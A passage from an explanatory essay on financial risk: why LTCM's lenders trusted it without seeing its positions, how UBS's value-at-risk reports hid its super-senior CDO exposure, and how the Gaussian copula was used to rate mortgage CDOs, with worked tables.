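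Salomon began selling before the Russian default. Its new owner closed the American arbitrage desk in July 1998 and had a different desk sell the positions. Costas Kaplanis, who ran Salomon's arbitrage trading worldwide, told MacKenzie that this second desk sold faster than it would have if it had been accountable for the losses, and that the sales hurt every fund with similar trades. More firms sold in August because managers lost their nerve, funds feared withdrawals and trading desks reached their value-at-risk limits.

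To test this explanation, MacKenzie compared markets where LTCM had different positions. If investors had simply been fleeing to safe assets, similar prices should have moved by similar amounts everywhere. Between June–July and September, average swap spreads rose by 23 basis points in the United States and 40 in Britain, where LTCM had bet that they would narrow. They rose by only 6 in France, where it had bet that they would widen, and by 7 in Japan, where its positions canceled out. Option prices followed a similar pattern, rising least in Japan, the one major market in the comparison where LTCM had not sold long-term index options.

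This is good evidence that prices moved most where LTCM was exposed, but it doesn't show who moved them. MacKenzie acknowledges that a run on LTCM would have had the same effect on prices as sales by its imitators. His price data came from JWM Partners, the fund's successor firm. Several of his main witnesses were former LTCM partners, who had an interest in presenting the crisis as hard to foresee.

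He also notes that JWM Partners roughly broke even in September 2001, when the attacks on New York and Washington caused another flight to safe assets and far fewer firms held these trades. But JWM used less leverage than LTCM, which could explain some of the difference.

Jorion and MacKenzie agree that LTCM was much less diversified than it appeared, but they differ on whether better statistics would have revealed this. If Jorion is right, data from a longer period would have given the partners a more realistic estimate of their risk. MacKenzie's account suggests that more data might not have helped much, because the crowd of imitators was new and so was absent from earlier periods. The partners could still have asked what would happen if everyone in the same trades had to sell at once. They knew that the involvement of other arbitrageurs would make their trades move together to some extent,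 but they badly underestimated how much.

### Overconfidence or bad luck

The fund's traders had often built the models themselves, so "deference" poorly describes what the partners did. MacKenzie rejects the popular charge of blind faith in mathematics because the traders treated the models as approximations and adjusted the results by judgment.

Strategic cover doesn't explain the partners' behavior well either. Their own stake in the fund grew from $150 million in 1994 to $1.6 billion in 1998, according to Times Higher Education's *A $4.5bn hole in the hedge*. LTCM's fees did give them a reason to take risks with other people's money. *Hedge Funds and the Collapse of Long-Term Capital Management* (Edwards, 1999) notes that the fund charged investors 2 percent of assets a year and 25 percent of profits. But if the partners had privately doubted their model, they probably would not have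 left so much of their own wealth in the fund.

The partners can reasonably claim bad luck. Many of their trades were sound if held long enough. The premium on Royal Dutch shares rose from about 8 percent to more than 17 percent at times during the crisis, but disappeared by the spring of 2001. Salomon's decision to sell had nothing to do with LTCM.

Still, the partners had to judge for themselves how much capital to hold in case the model was wrong, and overconfidence explains that judgment better than bad luck does. The fund's capital fell by about $4.4 billion in 1998, from $4.8 billion to $400 million. If it had kept the $2.7 billion it returned to investors and held the same positions, the same losses would have left it with about $3.1 billion, and its counterparties would have had less reason to panic.

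LTCM's lenders and investors could not make the same judgment because they had not seen the positions. The fund said its risk was similar to owning American shares without borrowing, and the Working Group thought the fund's creditors may simply have accepted this.

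## Why banks and investors trusted Long-Term Capital Management without seeing its positions

By the summer of 1998 about 75 firms were lending LTCM cash or bonds against collateral, about 50 were trading derivatives with it directly, and several dozen banks had promised it credit. They knew its monthly results and their own trades with it, but little about the rest of the portfolio. The President's Working Group on Financial Markets concluded that none of the fund's investors, creditors or counterparties "provided an effective check on its overall activities."

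### Disclosure, initial margin and exposure limits

A lender normally starts by asking what a borrower owns, owes and earns. Annual accounts show much of this for a manufacturer, but they are far less useful for a fund that trades every day. Two funds with the same balance sheet can run very different risks, and either may have changed its portfolio before the lender sees the accounts. A lender to a fund also needs to know how much the fund's value fluctuates and where its bets are concentrated.

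The lender can then ask for collateral. Its current exposure on a derivative is what it would cost to replace the contract if the borrower defaulted today. Variation margin is collateral that covers this exposure and changes as prices move. Initial margin is extra collateral that the borrower hands over at the start to cover future price moves. In a repo, the haircut, which is the gap between the bond's value and the cash advanced, also covers future price moves.

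Finally, the lender limits its total exposure to any one borrower. To do this, it needs to estimate potential future exposure, which is how much the replacement cost could rise over a given period. The calculation closely resembles value-at-risk. If a swap's value has a daily standard deviation of $1 million, its rise over ten days should exceed 2.326 × √10 × $1 million, or about $7.4 million, only 1 percent of the time. A cautious bank might ask for initial margin of that size.

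The table below follows one such swap, with invented prices in millions of dollars. When the swap's value rises, the bank gains and the fund owes it the difference.

| Stage | Cost to replace the swap | Collateral without initial margin | Bank's loss if the fund defaults | Collateral with initial margin | Bank's loss if the fund defaults |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The two sides sign the contract | 0 | 0 | 0 | 7.4 | 0 |
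| Prices drift and the fund pays variation margin | 3 | 3 | 0 | 10.4 | 0 |
| Prices jump, the fund can't pay, and the bank replaces the swap | 11 | 3 | 8 | 10.4 | 0.6 |

Without initial margin, the bank's current exposure after collateral is zero until the day prices jump. The bank then loses $8 million because the fund has run out of cash and can't post more variation margin. Even the protection from the initial margin in the example depends on the accuracy of the volatility estimate used to set it.

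### The terms LTCM obtained

LTCM generally paid no initial margin. It also obtained two-way collateral agreements, which required a bank to send the fund collateral when a contract moved in LTCM's favor. *Long-Term Capital Management* (1999), a report by Congress's audit agency, the General Accounting Office (now the Government Accountability Office), lists these among several favorable terms the fund received. The agency interviewed regulators and LTCM officials and collected information from the fourteen firms that rescued the fund.

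Less prestigious funds got worse terms. The Basle Committee on Banking Supervision's *Banks' Interactions with Highly Leveraged Institutions* (1999) describes how banks could require lower-rated funds to post initial margin, sometimes without promising collateral in return. But competition also affected those terms, and banks and funds often negotiated the final figure.

Banks also reserved the right to end their contracts if a fund's capital fell by a set proportion, usually about 20 percent, though some of the largest funds negotiated 40 to 50 percent. LTCM had $4.8 billion of capital in January 1998, $4.1 billion at the end of July and $2.3 billion at the end of August. A 20 percent trigger measured from January would have let a bank act in August, once capital fell below $3.84 billion. A 50 percent trigger would have made the bank wait until capital fell below $2.4 billion, close to the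 end of the month. The earlier trigger might only have started the run sooner, but the fund would have had $1.4 billion more to meet it.

LTCM's contracts didn't require it to post more collateral if it became riskier. So when the partners raised the fund's leverage at the end of 1997 by returning capital to investors, they didn't automatically trigger stricter terms.

### What each bank could see

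Banks typically received a large hedge fund's results every month, an unaudited balance sheet every quarter and audited accounts once a year. They usually received information about its derivatives only once a year, in totals too broad to show where the risks lay. They supplemented these reports with meetings and telephone calls. The Basle Committee found that the banks had no detailed understanding of the assumptions behind the funds' value-at-risk figures. Small, new funds tended to provide better information than large, established ones.

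No counterparty appears to have had a comprehensive view of LTCM's main positions. If the fund's 50 or so derivatives counterparties had held equal shares of its $750 billion of swaps, each would have seen $15 billion, or 2 percent, though the real shares were uneven. Even after the rescue, the partners refused to give Congress a public account of their trading, according to *The President's Working Group Study on Hedge Funds*, the transcript of a May 1999 hearing of the House Committee on Banking and Financial Services.

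Regulators could have added up the exposures, but each concentrated on its own industry. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which oversees American futures markets, received LTCM's 1997 accounts, which showed leverage of about 28 to 1 and more than $1 trillion of derivatives. The commission's staff reviewed the accounts along with more than 1,000 other statements and found no breach of the rules, since their job was to look for fraud and market manipulation rather than excessive risk.

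Securities firms voluntarily gave regulators lists of their 20 largest derivatives exposures. LTCM didn't appear as a significant exposure because the firms subtracted collateral from the amounts they listed. GAO accepted that the regulators might have missed the danger even if they had shared all their information, because they also relied on exposures after collateral was subtracted.

The Federal Reserve surveyed several large banks about hedge funds in late 1997 and early 1998. The banks reported adequate procedures and no concerns, citing the quality of their collateral, and examiners didn't independently check the banks' practices at the time. Days before officials visited LTCM in September 1998, the Federal Reserve's chairman, Alan Greenspan, told Congress that hedge funds were "strongly regulated by those who lend the money." But the banks that regulators relied on to check LTCM were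 relying heavily on the fund's own managers.

### Reputation, fees, collateral and curiosity

GAO reported a "halo" effect, in which lenders appeared to base credit decisions on the credentials of LTCM's partners instead of the usual analysis. The partners included two Nobel laureates and a former vice chairman of the Federal Reserve Board. Reputation also affected banks' internal credit ratings, which tended to be better for larger funds and those with strong past returns or well-regarded managers. A senior banker who saw only the rating could not have told how much of it was based on evidence about the fund's risks.

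Meriwether's record at Salomon and the fund's own returns probably mattered more to banks and investors in the early years than the Nobel Prize. Merton and Scholes received the prize in October 1997, more than three years after the fund began trading, so it explains less of the trust in the fund than the popular story suggests.

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Banks' Interactions with Highly Leveraged Institutions* (2000) reported that by then bankers and supervisors widely blamed excessive trust in the reputation of large hedge funds. They made this judgment in hindsight, and it was less embarrassing for bankers than admitting they had lowered their standards for profit.

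Good evidence also points to a profit motive. Banks earned trading revenue from hedge funds, and LTCM was willing to take on risks that the banks wanted to shed. A bank that insisted on initial margin could lose this business to a rival that didn't. The Working Group found that some firms had sound policies but appeared to depart from them under pressure to make money. In some banks, the business side seems to have had more influence over credit decisions than the credit department.

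These compromises looked safe because most of LTCM's counterparties held enough collateral to cover what the fund owed them at that day's prices, so their reported exposure was close to zero. UBS's super-senior tranches later disappeared from internal reports in much the same way.

Many banks estimated their potential future exposure, and the estimates often looked alarming. A common method took the highest exposure that a swap might reach over its whole life, at a confidence level such as 95 percent. Bankers thought these figures were too high and tended to leave them out of decisions or apply them very loosely. The Basle Committee partly agreed, because a peak several years away is a poor guide to what a bank could lose while replacing a contract over a few days. But relatively few banks developed a better measure, and banks generally didn't stress test their exposures to major hedge funds.

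Bankers deferred to models selectively. They relied on the reassuring figure for current exposure and discounted the worrying one for future exposure, which suggests that they acted out of convenience at least as much as trust in mathematics.

According to the Basle Committee, counterparties relaxed their credit standards partly because they were eager to learn about LTCM's strategies. Some of these firms ran similar trades and competed with the fund, so it had a good reason to hide its positions from the people who were supposed to assess them.

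### How LTCM cost UBS its chairman

A few banks had both lent to LTCM and invested in it. Union Bank of Switzerland, which merged with Swiss Bank Corporation in June 1998 to form UBS, took the largest loss.

In 1997 Union Bank of Switzerland sold LTCM's partners a seven-year option on $800 million of the fund's shares, for a premium of about $300 million. To hedge the option, the bank bought $800 million of the shares. It invested another $266 million in the fund on its own account.

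The option let the partners claim most of the gain on the $800 million if the fund did well, while UBS would bear the loss if it failed, less the $300 million it had received. The seller of an option on ordinary shares can limit its loss by selling some of the shares as their price falls, but UBS couldn't easily do this because there was no market for stakes in LTCM.

UBS lost about 950 million Swiss francs, or roughly $700 million. Its chairman, Mathis Cabiallavetta, who had run Union Bank of Switzerland when it made the deal, resigned in October 1998, and three other senior executives left with him. The chief executive, Marcel Ospel, who had come from Swiss Bank Corporation, stayed. He later became chairman and stepped down in 2008 over the bank's mortgage losses.

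The bank had tied up more than $1 billion in shares that it could not quickly sell. As a shareholder, it had no collateral, so it was relying on the partners' ability to manage the fund.

### Were the lenders being sensible?

The lenders' best defense is that none of them had risked its survival on LTCM. GAO reports that the fund was not among the largest credit exposures of any regulated firm. If it had defaulted, some firms might have lost $300 million to $500 million each. The eight American firms in the rescue each had between $4.7 billion and $42.7 billion in capital, so a $500 million loss would have cost the smallest about 11 percent of its capital and the largest about 1 percent. Regulators didn't expect such losses to bankrupt the main creditors.

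Daily collateral systems also worked well during the crisis. Most banks had secured their direct exposures with cash or securities they could sell, and much of LTCM's collateral consisted of government bonds. The fund's leverage did not look unusual to a lender that thought of it as a kind of investment bank, although the Securities and Exchange Commission considered large securities firms' assets less volatile than LTCM's.

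A bank could not work out its potential loss even from its own trades with the fund, because after a default dozens of firms would have been selling collateral and replacing contracts at once, driving up the cost for all of them. A bank with similar positions would have lost money on those too. The loss estimates that make the lenders look prudent were rough figures that the fund and its counterparties produced around the time of the near-collapse, when the danger was already obvious.

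The defense is also weaker for banks that had promised LTCM credit lines. They held little or no collateral against those lines and would have lost nearly everything the fund had borrowed on them if it had failed. LTCM drew much of that money only when it was already in trouble.

Other firms refused to relax their standards and did no business with the fund. LTCM's officials told GAO that these firms expected too little information about its strategies. Their refusal shows that a lender could recognize the problem from the fund's unwillingness to answer questions, without seeing its positions or understanding its models.

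Self-interest explains why no bank protected the financial system as a whole, since a bank that cut its own lending would have borne all the lost business while others got most of the benefit. But self-interest doesn't explain why so many banks failed to estimate how much they themselves could lose. Deference to the partners' reputation helps explain that failure, and collateral and fees made it easy for banks to skip the estimate.

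### What lenders changed, and Archegos

After the rescue, banks cut their lending to hedge funds, and some left the business. Many banks collected initial margin on new trades, and some asked market-risk specialists to help credit analysts interpret what the funds told them. Some also added early-warning triggers that would take effect well before a fund's capital fell far enough to end its contracts.

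The improvements were uneven. The Basel Committee found in January 2000 that large funds were still reluctant to share sensitive information and that competition might already be weakening credit standards again.

Supervisors had also considered a central register that would have shown lenders the total each large fund owed to banks around the world. The Financial Stability Forum, a body of national and international financial authorities, did not recommend one in its *Report of the Working Group on Highly Leveraged Institutions* (2000). It mainly recommended better risk management by lenders, closer supervision of those lenders and more public disclosure by funds.

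In March 2021 Archegos Capital Management, which invested the personal fortune of the former hedge fund manager Bill Hwang, defaulted on its banks. It had made huge bets on a small group of shares through swaps with several banks, none of which saw the whole position. Credit Suisse lost about $5.5 billion. The bank did ask for initial margin, but the margin averaged only about 7.5 percent on the swaps. Archegos had also exceeded the bank's limits on potential exposure for months.

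Unlike LTCM, Archegos lied to its banks about its portfolio, and a jury convicted its founder, Bill Hwang, of fraud in 2024. Honest answers might have led the banks to act sooner. But Credit Suisse already had a warning in its own exposure figures and didn't act on it in time.

In 2024 the Basel Committee proposed replacing its 1999 guidance on lending to highly leveraged firms, citing "long-standing industry weaknesses," according to The Asian Banker's *Basel Committee publishes consultation on guidelines for counterparty credit risk management*. The proposal called for thorough checks on counterparties at the start of a relationship and throughout it, as the committee had in 1999.

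## Value-at-risk in reports to chief executives and boards

A bank's chief executive can ask about any position the bank holds, whereas LTCM's lenders had no right to see the fund's positions. But a large bank has too many positions for one person to read, so from the 1990s banks commonly summarized them with value-at-risk (VaR). The positions that did UBS the most damage in 2007 barely affected its VaR.

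### From trading desks to annual reports

In the 1970s and 1980s financial firms moved into currencies, futures, swaps and options, and each trading desk measured risk in its own way, so firms could not add the results together. *History of Value-at-Risk* (Holton, 2002) traces an early remedy to the Securities and Exchange Commission, which in 1980 set the capital that American securities firms needed for each type of asset. The amounts were intended to cover losses over 30 days with 95 percent confidence. Firms had to do this calculation for their quarterly filings, and they soon adapted it for their own use.

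Around the end of the 1980s, J.P. Morgan's new chairman, Dennis Weatherstone, asked for a daily report that measured and explained the risks of the whole firm. In October 1994 the bank published its method as RiskMetrics, in a fifty-page document with free data on about twenty markets. *Return to RiskMetrics* (2001) describes how the method became the industry's benchmark when firms had few common standards.

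Harry Markowitz proposed one of the earliest value-at-risk measures in 1952 and wanted its estimates to "combine statistical techniques and the judgment of practical men." A bank could later take its volatilities and correlations from a free data set without applying any judgment of its own.

Regulators then gave VaR official standing. In the early 1990s banking and securities regulators tried to agree on a single international formula for market risk. The talks failed after the Securities and Exchange Commission calculated that the leading proposal might cut American securities firms' capital requirements by 70 percent or more. The Basle Committee's market-risk amendment of 1996 instead let banks calculate their requirements with their own VaR models.

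Jorion explains that one of the conditions banks had to meet was to use their regulatory VaR directly in management decisions. This made it harder to keep one model for the supervisor and another for the business. But it also meant that supervisors chose the ten-day period and 99 percent level behind the figure executives used. A position with a low VaR now took up little of a bank's internal limits and capital.

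The capital charge also responded slowly to changes in VaR, because it normally depended on the average over 60 days. If VaR had stood at $100 million for months and then doubled overnight, a charge of three times the average would have risen from $300 million to only $305 million. This slowness made the charge a poor warning of rising risk, but Jorion used it to defend the rules against the accusation that they had forced banks to sell in 1998.

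Banks' published reports gave shareholders VaR, which measures ordinary losses, but usually not stress-test results, which measure extreme losses. UBS said in its annual report for 2007 that it and most of its peers did not publish stress-test results because firms' scenarios differed so much that comparisons could mislead.

### What drops out on the way up

UBS calculated VaR by historical simulation, using five years of market data. Many securities have no useful price history, so banks represent each one by risk factors that do have a history, such as the yields on similar bonds. This step, called mapping, omits any feature of the security that those risk factors don't capture.

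UBS acknowledged that it had tracked the assets behind its mortgage securities only by broad category. The Swiss Federal Banking Commission found that the bank's systems also held too little detail, such as the year lenders had made the loans. The bank's market-risk officers had no access to non-public information about issuers, so they relied heavily on outside ratings.

UBS then subtracted positions that should lose money from those that should gain when the same risk factor moved. In August 2007 it had 173.8 billion Swiss francs of positions that would gain from a rise in the American mortgage market and 66.1 billion that would gain from a fall. The net figure of 107.7 billion is a fair measure of exposure only if gains on one side offset losses on the other. It also leaves out how much the bank could lose if its hedges failed.

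Combining the VaRs of several desks into one total further obscures individual risks. Suppose a bank has a VaR of $100 million and adds an unrelated business with a VaR of $20 million. The new total under the bell-curve method is √(100² + 20²), or about $102 million. This correctly allows for diversification, but a director who watched only the total would hardly notice the new business. If the two businesses turned out to move together, the total would be $120 million.

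Each year the office of UBS's chairman approved a ten-day VaR limit for the whole bank and divided it among the divisions. The Swiss Federal Banking Commission reports that the bank repeatedly refused requests for higher risk limits and turned down some loans to heavily indebted companies. But a desk whose positions added almost nothing to VaR could keep growing without using up its limit.

Division heads and the group's chief risk officer received daily reports on material positions. The executive board and the directors received consolidated reports, which drew on the divisions' monthly and quarterly reports and included commentary as well as figures. Directors therefore saw more than a single number, but they did not see the full size of the positions the bank considered hedged.

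### How a thin hedge produced a VaR of almost zero

UBS published its account of the losses in a report to shareholders in April 2008. *UBS admits recent failings in damning report*, a Risk.net article, describes it as a 45-page summary of a longer document for the Swiss regulator. The bank's lawyers and internal auditors prepared the longer document with outside help, according to Global Custodian's *UBS Issues Shareholder Report On Write-downs*. The accounting firm KPMG confirmed only that the shorter version was a reasonable summary.

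A bank investigating itself has reasons to blame systems instead of people, and UBS did not try to establish which managers were responsible. But the regulator confirmed the bank's conclusions on all the main points.

Salmon's *How UBS Lost Money on Super-Senior Bonds* quotes figures from the shareholder report showing that UBS had bought $20.8 billion of its $50 billion in super-senior tranches from other firms. This undermines the excuse that the bank was simply stuck with tranches it had created and could not sell. The super-senior tranches caused half of the bank's total losses up to the end of 2007.

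UBS insured some of the tranches individually. It hedged the largest group with Amplified Mortgage Portfolio trades, which covered only the first few percent of losses. The table below shows how such a hedge would work on a hypothetical $10 billion holding, with protection against the first 3 percent of losses.

| Fall in value | Loss on the tranches | Hedge pays | Net loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | $50 million | $50 million | 0 |
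| 3% | $300 million | $300 million | 0 |
| 10% | $1 billion | $300 million | $700 million |
| 43% | $4.3 billion | $300 million | $4 billion |

If AAA securities never fell by more than 3 percent in the historical sample, every simulated loss after the hedge is zero, and so are the VaR and expected shortfall calculated from that sample. The last row is closest to what happened. By mid-2008 UBS had written down its super-senior tranches by $21.7 billion, or about 43 percent of the $50 billion.

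The hedge also made creating more CDOs look prudent. While UBS was collecting securities for a new CDO, it held them without a hedge. Once the CDO was complete, the bank kept the super-senior tranche and hedged it. The managers in charge believed this reduced the bank's risk, because a hedged AAA holding had replaced an unhedged pool of mortgage securities.

UBS had a rule that might have exposed the problem. Its risk controllers were supposed to check whether a position's reported risk was reasonable given the revenue it produced. That check should have raised questions about the super-senior strategy, which was to hedge each tranche and book the small return immediately, because it let the desk report revenue with almost no VaR.

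Ten-day VaR also captures little of the risk in a holding that takes months to sell. The CDO desk was convinced it could sell or further hedge its $50 billion of tranches at short notice. Another unit, which managed UBS's cash reserves, had put about $30 billion into asset-backed securities that it expected it could sell within a month. It could not sell them at an acceptable price, and the bank wrote down its liquidity reserves by $1.99 billion.

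Senior management at UBS did start to examine the positions behind the reported figures. Dillon Read Capital Management, an investment business that UBS had set up, lost money on mortgage securities and closed in 2007. While the bank was analyzing those losses, its internal auditors told a senior risk committee how suddenly a CDO's AAA tranche could lose its protection. The committee asked for a detailed review of the investment bank's own positions, but the results arrived only after the crisis had begun.

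### Days in 2007 when losses exceeded VaR

*VAR exceptions reflect volatile season* (2007), an article on Risk.net, compares how often five banks' daily losses exceeded VaR in the first three quarters of 2007. The last column of the table below shows the average number of exceptions an accurate model would produce in a quarter of 63 trading days.

| Bank | VaR level | First half of 2007 | Third quarter | Expected per quarter |
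|---|---|---|---|---|
| UBS | 99% | 0 | 16 | 0.6 |
| Credit Suisse | 99% | 2 | 7 | 0.6 |
| Bear Stearns | 95% | 1 | 10 | 3 |
| Goldman Sachs | 95% | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| Lehman Brothers | 95% | 0 | 3 | 3 |

Comparing the raw counts is misleading because the banks used different confidence levels. Lehman had three exceptions, the number an accurate model should produce in a quarter. Over all three quarters, Goldman had six, fewer than the roughly nine expected. Bear Stearns had eleven, close to the expected number for the period, but ten of them fell in one quarter.

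UBS and Credit Suisse had far too many exceptions, which are days when losses exceed VaR. The Basel rules' red zone starts at ten exceptions in a year, and UBS had 16 in a single quarter. These were its first exceptions since 1998. At about 250 trading days a year, an accurate 99 percent VaR would have produced roughly 21 exceptions between the start of 1999 and the middle of 2007. UBS had none, so its VaR was almost certainly too high for ordinary trading. Executives could easily have taken this record as proof that the model was cautious about everything.

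Even with the 16 exceptions, losses exceeded VaR on about 0.7 percent of trading days from 1999 to September 2007, so the model met its 1 percent standard over the whole period.

The number of exceptions also doesn't show how much a bank lost. UBS's subprime write-downs for 2007 were $18.7 billion, according to *UBS admits recent failings in damning report*. Merrill Lynch reported losing $12.1 billion on its trading and related positions in 2007, after gaining $7.2 billion the year before. It admitted that VaR had "significantly underestimated actual losses."

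UBS discovered the extent of its mortgage exposure in August 2007, but its investment bank's VaR did not peak until the fourth quarter. Each update of the five-year price history added more of the crisis and raised the VaR of positions that UBS already held, many of which it could not sell by then. This delay is more informative than a direct comparison of a ten-day VaR with a year of write-downs, which would be unfair because losses can accumulate over many ten-day periods.

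### Whether better inputs would have been enough

Defenders of VaR can reply that boards never relied on it alone. UBS also ran stress tests, limited its exposure to individual issuers and market factors, and could set extra limits on complex or hard-to-sell products. On this view, the problem was the inputs to these measures. No formula, they would argue, could have corrected the bank's mistakes of treating a AAA rating on a CDO like any other AAA rating and a small hedge as full protection.

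This is largely right about the formula, as the zero expected shortfall in the hedge example shows. But most of the additional measures used the same inputs, so they were not independent checks. UBS admitted that the effectiveness of its limits on market factors "depends critically upon the way risk positions are represented." Its limits on individual issuers were poorly suited to mortgage securities, because a separate legal entity usually issues each one. Losses in 2007 exceeded even the stress-test estimates.

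Most of UBS's business lines had no ceiling on the face value of super-senior tranches, although such a ceiling would not have required a rating, a price history or an opinion about hedges. The shareholder report blamed the investment bank's dependence on VaR as well as VaR's inputs. *UBS report lists failures in risk management* says it called that dependence "inappropriate."

UBS's trust in its risk measures also helps explain why it had so few simple limits. It charged all its businesses the same favorable rate for internal funding, whatever they did with the money, because it believed its risk controls were sensitive enough to catch problems. In March 2007 a senior risk committee rejected hard limits on the size of the balance sheet for the time being. The Swiss Federal Banking Commission considered this a legitimate business judgment, but ruled that UBS had broken Swiss banking law by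 failing to assess and limit the risks of its super-senior tranches and other mortgage holdings.

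## How the Gaussian copula was used to rate and price mortgage securities

UBS's risk controllers relied on the rating agencies' AAA ratings. To rate the tranches of a CDO, the agencies had to estimate how likely each security in the pool was to default and how closely the defaults were linked. They used the Gaussian copula, a family of models that links the debts in a pool through correlated normal variables. The simplest version has two inputs and can be written on one line.

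### The one-factor model

Suppose every debt in a pool has a score, X, that falls as the borrower's finances get worse:

X = √r × M + √(1 − r) × Z

M is a factor common to all the debts, such as the state of the economy, and Z is a shock that affects only one debt. M, Z and X each follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The correlation between the scores of any two debts is r.

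A debt defaults if its score falls below a threshold. Let N be the normal distribution function, which gives the chance that a normal variable falls below a given value, and let N⁻¹ be its inverse. A threshold of N⁻¹(p) gives each debt a default probability of p. For a probability of 5 percent, the threshold is −1.645.

For any given value of M, the remaining shocks are independent, and each debt defaults with probability

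N[(N⁻¹(p) − √r × M) / √(1 − r)]

In a very large pool the individual shocks average out, so this is also the share of debts that default. With p = 5 percent and r = 0.3, about 2.5 percent of the debts default when M is at its average, and 30 percent default when M is 2.2 standard deviations below it. The chance that more than 30 percent default is therefore the chance that M falls even lower than that. For any share x, the chance is

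P(share > x) = N[(N⁻¹(p) − √(1 − r) × N⁻¹(x)) / √r]

The table below gives the chance that more than 30 percent of the pool defaults. If defaulted debts pay nothing, this is also the chance that a senior tranche with 30 percent of the pool beneath it loses money.

| Default probability of each debt | Correlation 0.1 | Correlation 0.3 | Correlation 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.014% | 1.4% | 4.5% |
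| 10% | 0.7% | 6.2% | 11% |
| 20% | 14% | 23% | 26% |

At a default probability of 5 percent, raising the correlation from 0.1 to 0.3 makes a tranche almost a hundred times as likely to suffer a loss, which is easily enough for it to lose its AAA rating. But correlation only changes how defaults cluster, not the average share of debts that default, which stays at 5 percent. At that default probability, no correlation raises the chance of a loss above about 6 percent. Raising the default probability to 20 percent increases the chance of a loss to 14 percent, even with a correlation of only 0.1. For an agency that assumed a default probability of 5 percent and a correlation of 0.3, underestimating defaults was therefore more dangerous than underestimating correlation.

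Evidence from the crisis also points to default probability. For her Harvard undergraduate thesis, *The Story of the CDO Market Meltdown*, Barnett-Hart (2009) collected data on 735 ABS CDOs. She concluded that they performed badly mainly because they contained low-quality housing debt from 2006 and 2007, according to the abstract quoted by HousingWire.

### From bank loans to broken hearts

Oldrich Vasicek, a probability theorist, developed the formula between 1987 and 1991. In *The Formula That Killed Wall Street*, MacKenzie and Spears (2013) trace it to his employer's failed plan for banks to swap some of their own loans for shares in a larger, more varied pool. The plan required a way to value both the loans and the shares. Vasicek had almost no data on how companies' defaults were related. He took the standard model of how asset values fluctuate and assumed that the values of different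 companies' assets had a normal correlation structure.

J.P. Morgan used the same framework in CreditMetrics, a system for measuring credit risk that it released in 1997. Unlike Vasicek's formula, which assumes that every borrower is equally likely to default, CreditMetrics allowed the probability of default to vary by borrower and estimated losses by Monte Carlo simulation.

Both models covered a single period and showed only whether a company defaulted within it. David X. Li, a statistician and actuary at the Canadian Imperial Bank of Commerce, needed to know when a company would default, because the contracts his traders sold ran for years. He found a method in life insurance. Some annuities keep paying a surviving spouse, and insurers priced them as if the two deaths were independent, although people are more likely to die after losing a husband or wife. Jacques Carriere, a former colleague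 of Li's, and two other researchers modeled this "broken heart" effect with a copula. Allowing for the effect reduced the value of a joint annuity by about 5 percent.

A copula is a function that joins separate probability distributions into one. If F(x) is the chance that the wife dies by age x and G(y) is the chance that the husband dies by age y, the chance that both happen is

H(x, y) = C[F(x), G(y)]

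where C is the copula. Li treated a company's default as a death. He could estimate each company's survival time from the prices of its bonds and then join the survival times with a copula. In doing so, he showed that Vasicek's model and CreditMetrics had used a Gaussian copula all along without calling it that.

Li's bank was using his method by about 1997, and he published it in 2000. He later said in *Copulas, credit portfolios, and the broken heart syndrome* (Puccetti and Scherer, 2018) that he had offered a general framework and had not specifically advocated the Gaussian copula, let alone the one-factor version. His 2000 paper did list several other copulas. He thought the Gaussian copula became popular because it was simple and had an economic interpretation.

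### Working backward from prices

Banks' derivatives desks used the model mainly to price and hedge CDOs of corporate debt. From 2003–04 they could also check it against market prices, because banks had begun trading standard tranches based on fixed lists of companies. A trader could use a tranche's price to calculate the implied correlation, which is the correlation that would produce that price in the model.

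A tranche's price doesn't always fit exactly one correlation. In the example with a 5 percent default probability and a 30 percent cutoff, if the price of a very thin tranche at the cutoff implies a 4.5 percent chance of a loss, the correlation is 0.6. If it implies a 5.5 percent chance, correlations of 0.75 and 0.99 both fit. If it implies an 8 percent chance, no correlation fits. Traders ran into both problems, especially with mezzanine tranches. In 2004 J.P. Morgan promoted a variant called base correlation that avoided the problems in most cases. It replaced each tranche with a pair of hypothetical tranches that both absorbed losses from the first dollar.

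All tranches of a CDO depend on the same debts, so their prices should all imply the same correlation. They never did, and the top tranche always needed a higher correlation than the mezzanine tranches. Traders gave each tranche its own correlation, which made the model match market prices exactly without explaining them. Before the crisis, one quant told MacKenzie and Spears that the model was "an elaborate interpolation" (*A device for being able to book P&L*, 2013). Most of the quants they interviewed still used it, partly because accountants and risk controllers did. During the crisis, and briefly in 2005, prices moved so far that on some days no correlation could reproduce them.

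Mortgage CDOs often belonged to other desks, which did much less of this work. With the partial exception of Goldman Sachs, banks that modeled these CDOs at all either projected the mortgage payments using their own guesses about defaults or took default probabilities from the securities' credit ratings. Valuations based on the ratings were not an independent check on the agencies, because they started from the agencies' opinion.

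### How the agencies rated a pool of mortgage tranches

Each agency had one group that rated mortgage securities and another that rated CDOs. By the time a bank proposed an ABS CDO, the mortgage group had usually rated the securities in the CDO's pool. The CDO group converted those ratings into default probabilities, added assumptions about correlation, and simulated losses on the pool to see which of the CDO's tranches qualified as AAA.

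Standard & Poor's introduced a simulation program for this, CDO Evaluator, in November 2001. It assumed a correlation of 0.3 between two asset-backed securities from the same sector, such as two subprime mortgage securities. This was the figure it already used for two companies in the same industry. MacKenzie and Spears explain that the agencies had little data on how asset-backed securities defaulted together, so they relied largely on judgment and kept close to their corporate figures. (Li recalls the three main agencies adopting the Gaussian copula only around 2004 or 2005. He may mean his own multi-period version, which Standard & Poor's adopted in December 2005.)

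Moody's also lacked data on the correlations between securities. Gary Witt, a former manager in its CDO unit, told the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission that the firm "made them up" after asking its analysts how related they thought the securities were. Moody's later based its estimates on a period of rising house prices and few mortgage defaults. *The CDO Machine* reports that the new method treated two mortgage securities as less correlated than two securities backed by credit card or car loans.

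A correlation that suits two companies can be badly wrong for two mortgage tranches. A company can fail because of a lawsuit or a bad product while its rivals prosper, but a mortgage pool contains thousands of loans, so one family's divorce or illness hardly affects it. The pool's losses depend almost entirely on what its borrowers have in common, such as house prices and interest rates, and other pools share those risks.

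Suppose each mortgage has a 5 percent chance of default, the correlation between mortgages is only 0.1, and a thin mezzanine tranche fails if more than 15 percent of its pool defaults. Under the one-factor formula, the tranche has a 1.8 percent chance of failing. Now suppose a CDO buys 100 such tranches from different pools, and its senior investors lose money if more than 30 fail.

| Method | Chance of a loss for the CDO's senior investors |
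|---|---|
| Treat the tranches like companies, with a correlation of 0.3 | 0.13% |
| Apply the formula to the mortgages, with one factor for all the pools | 1.8% |

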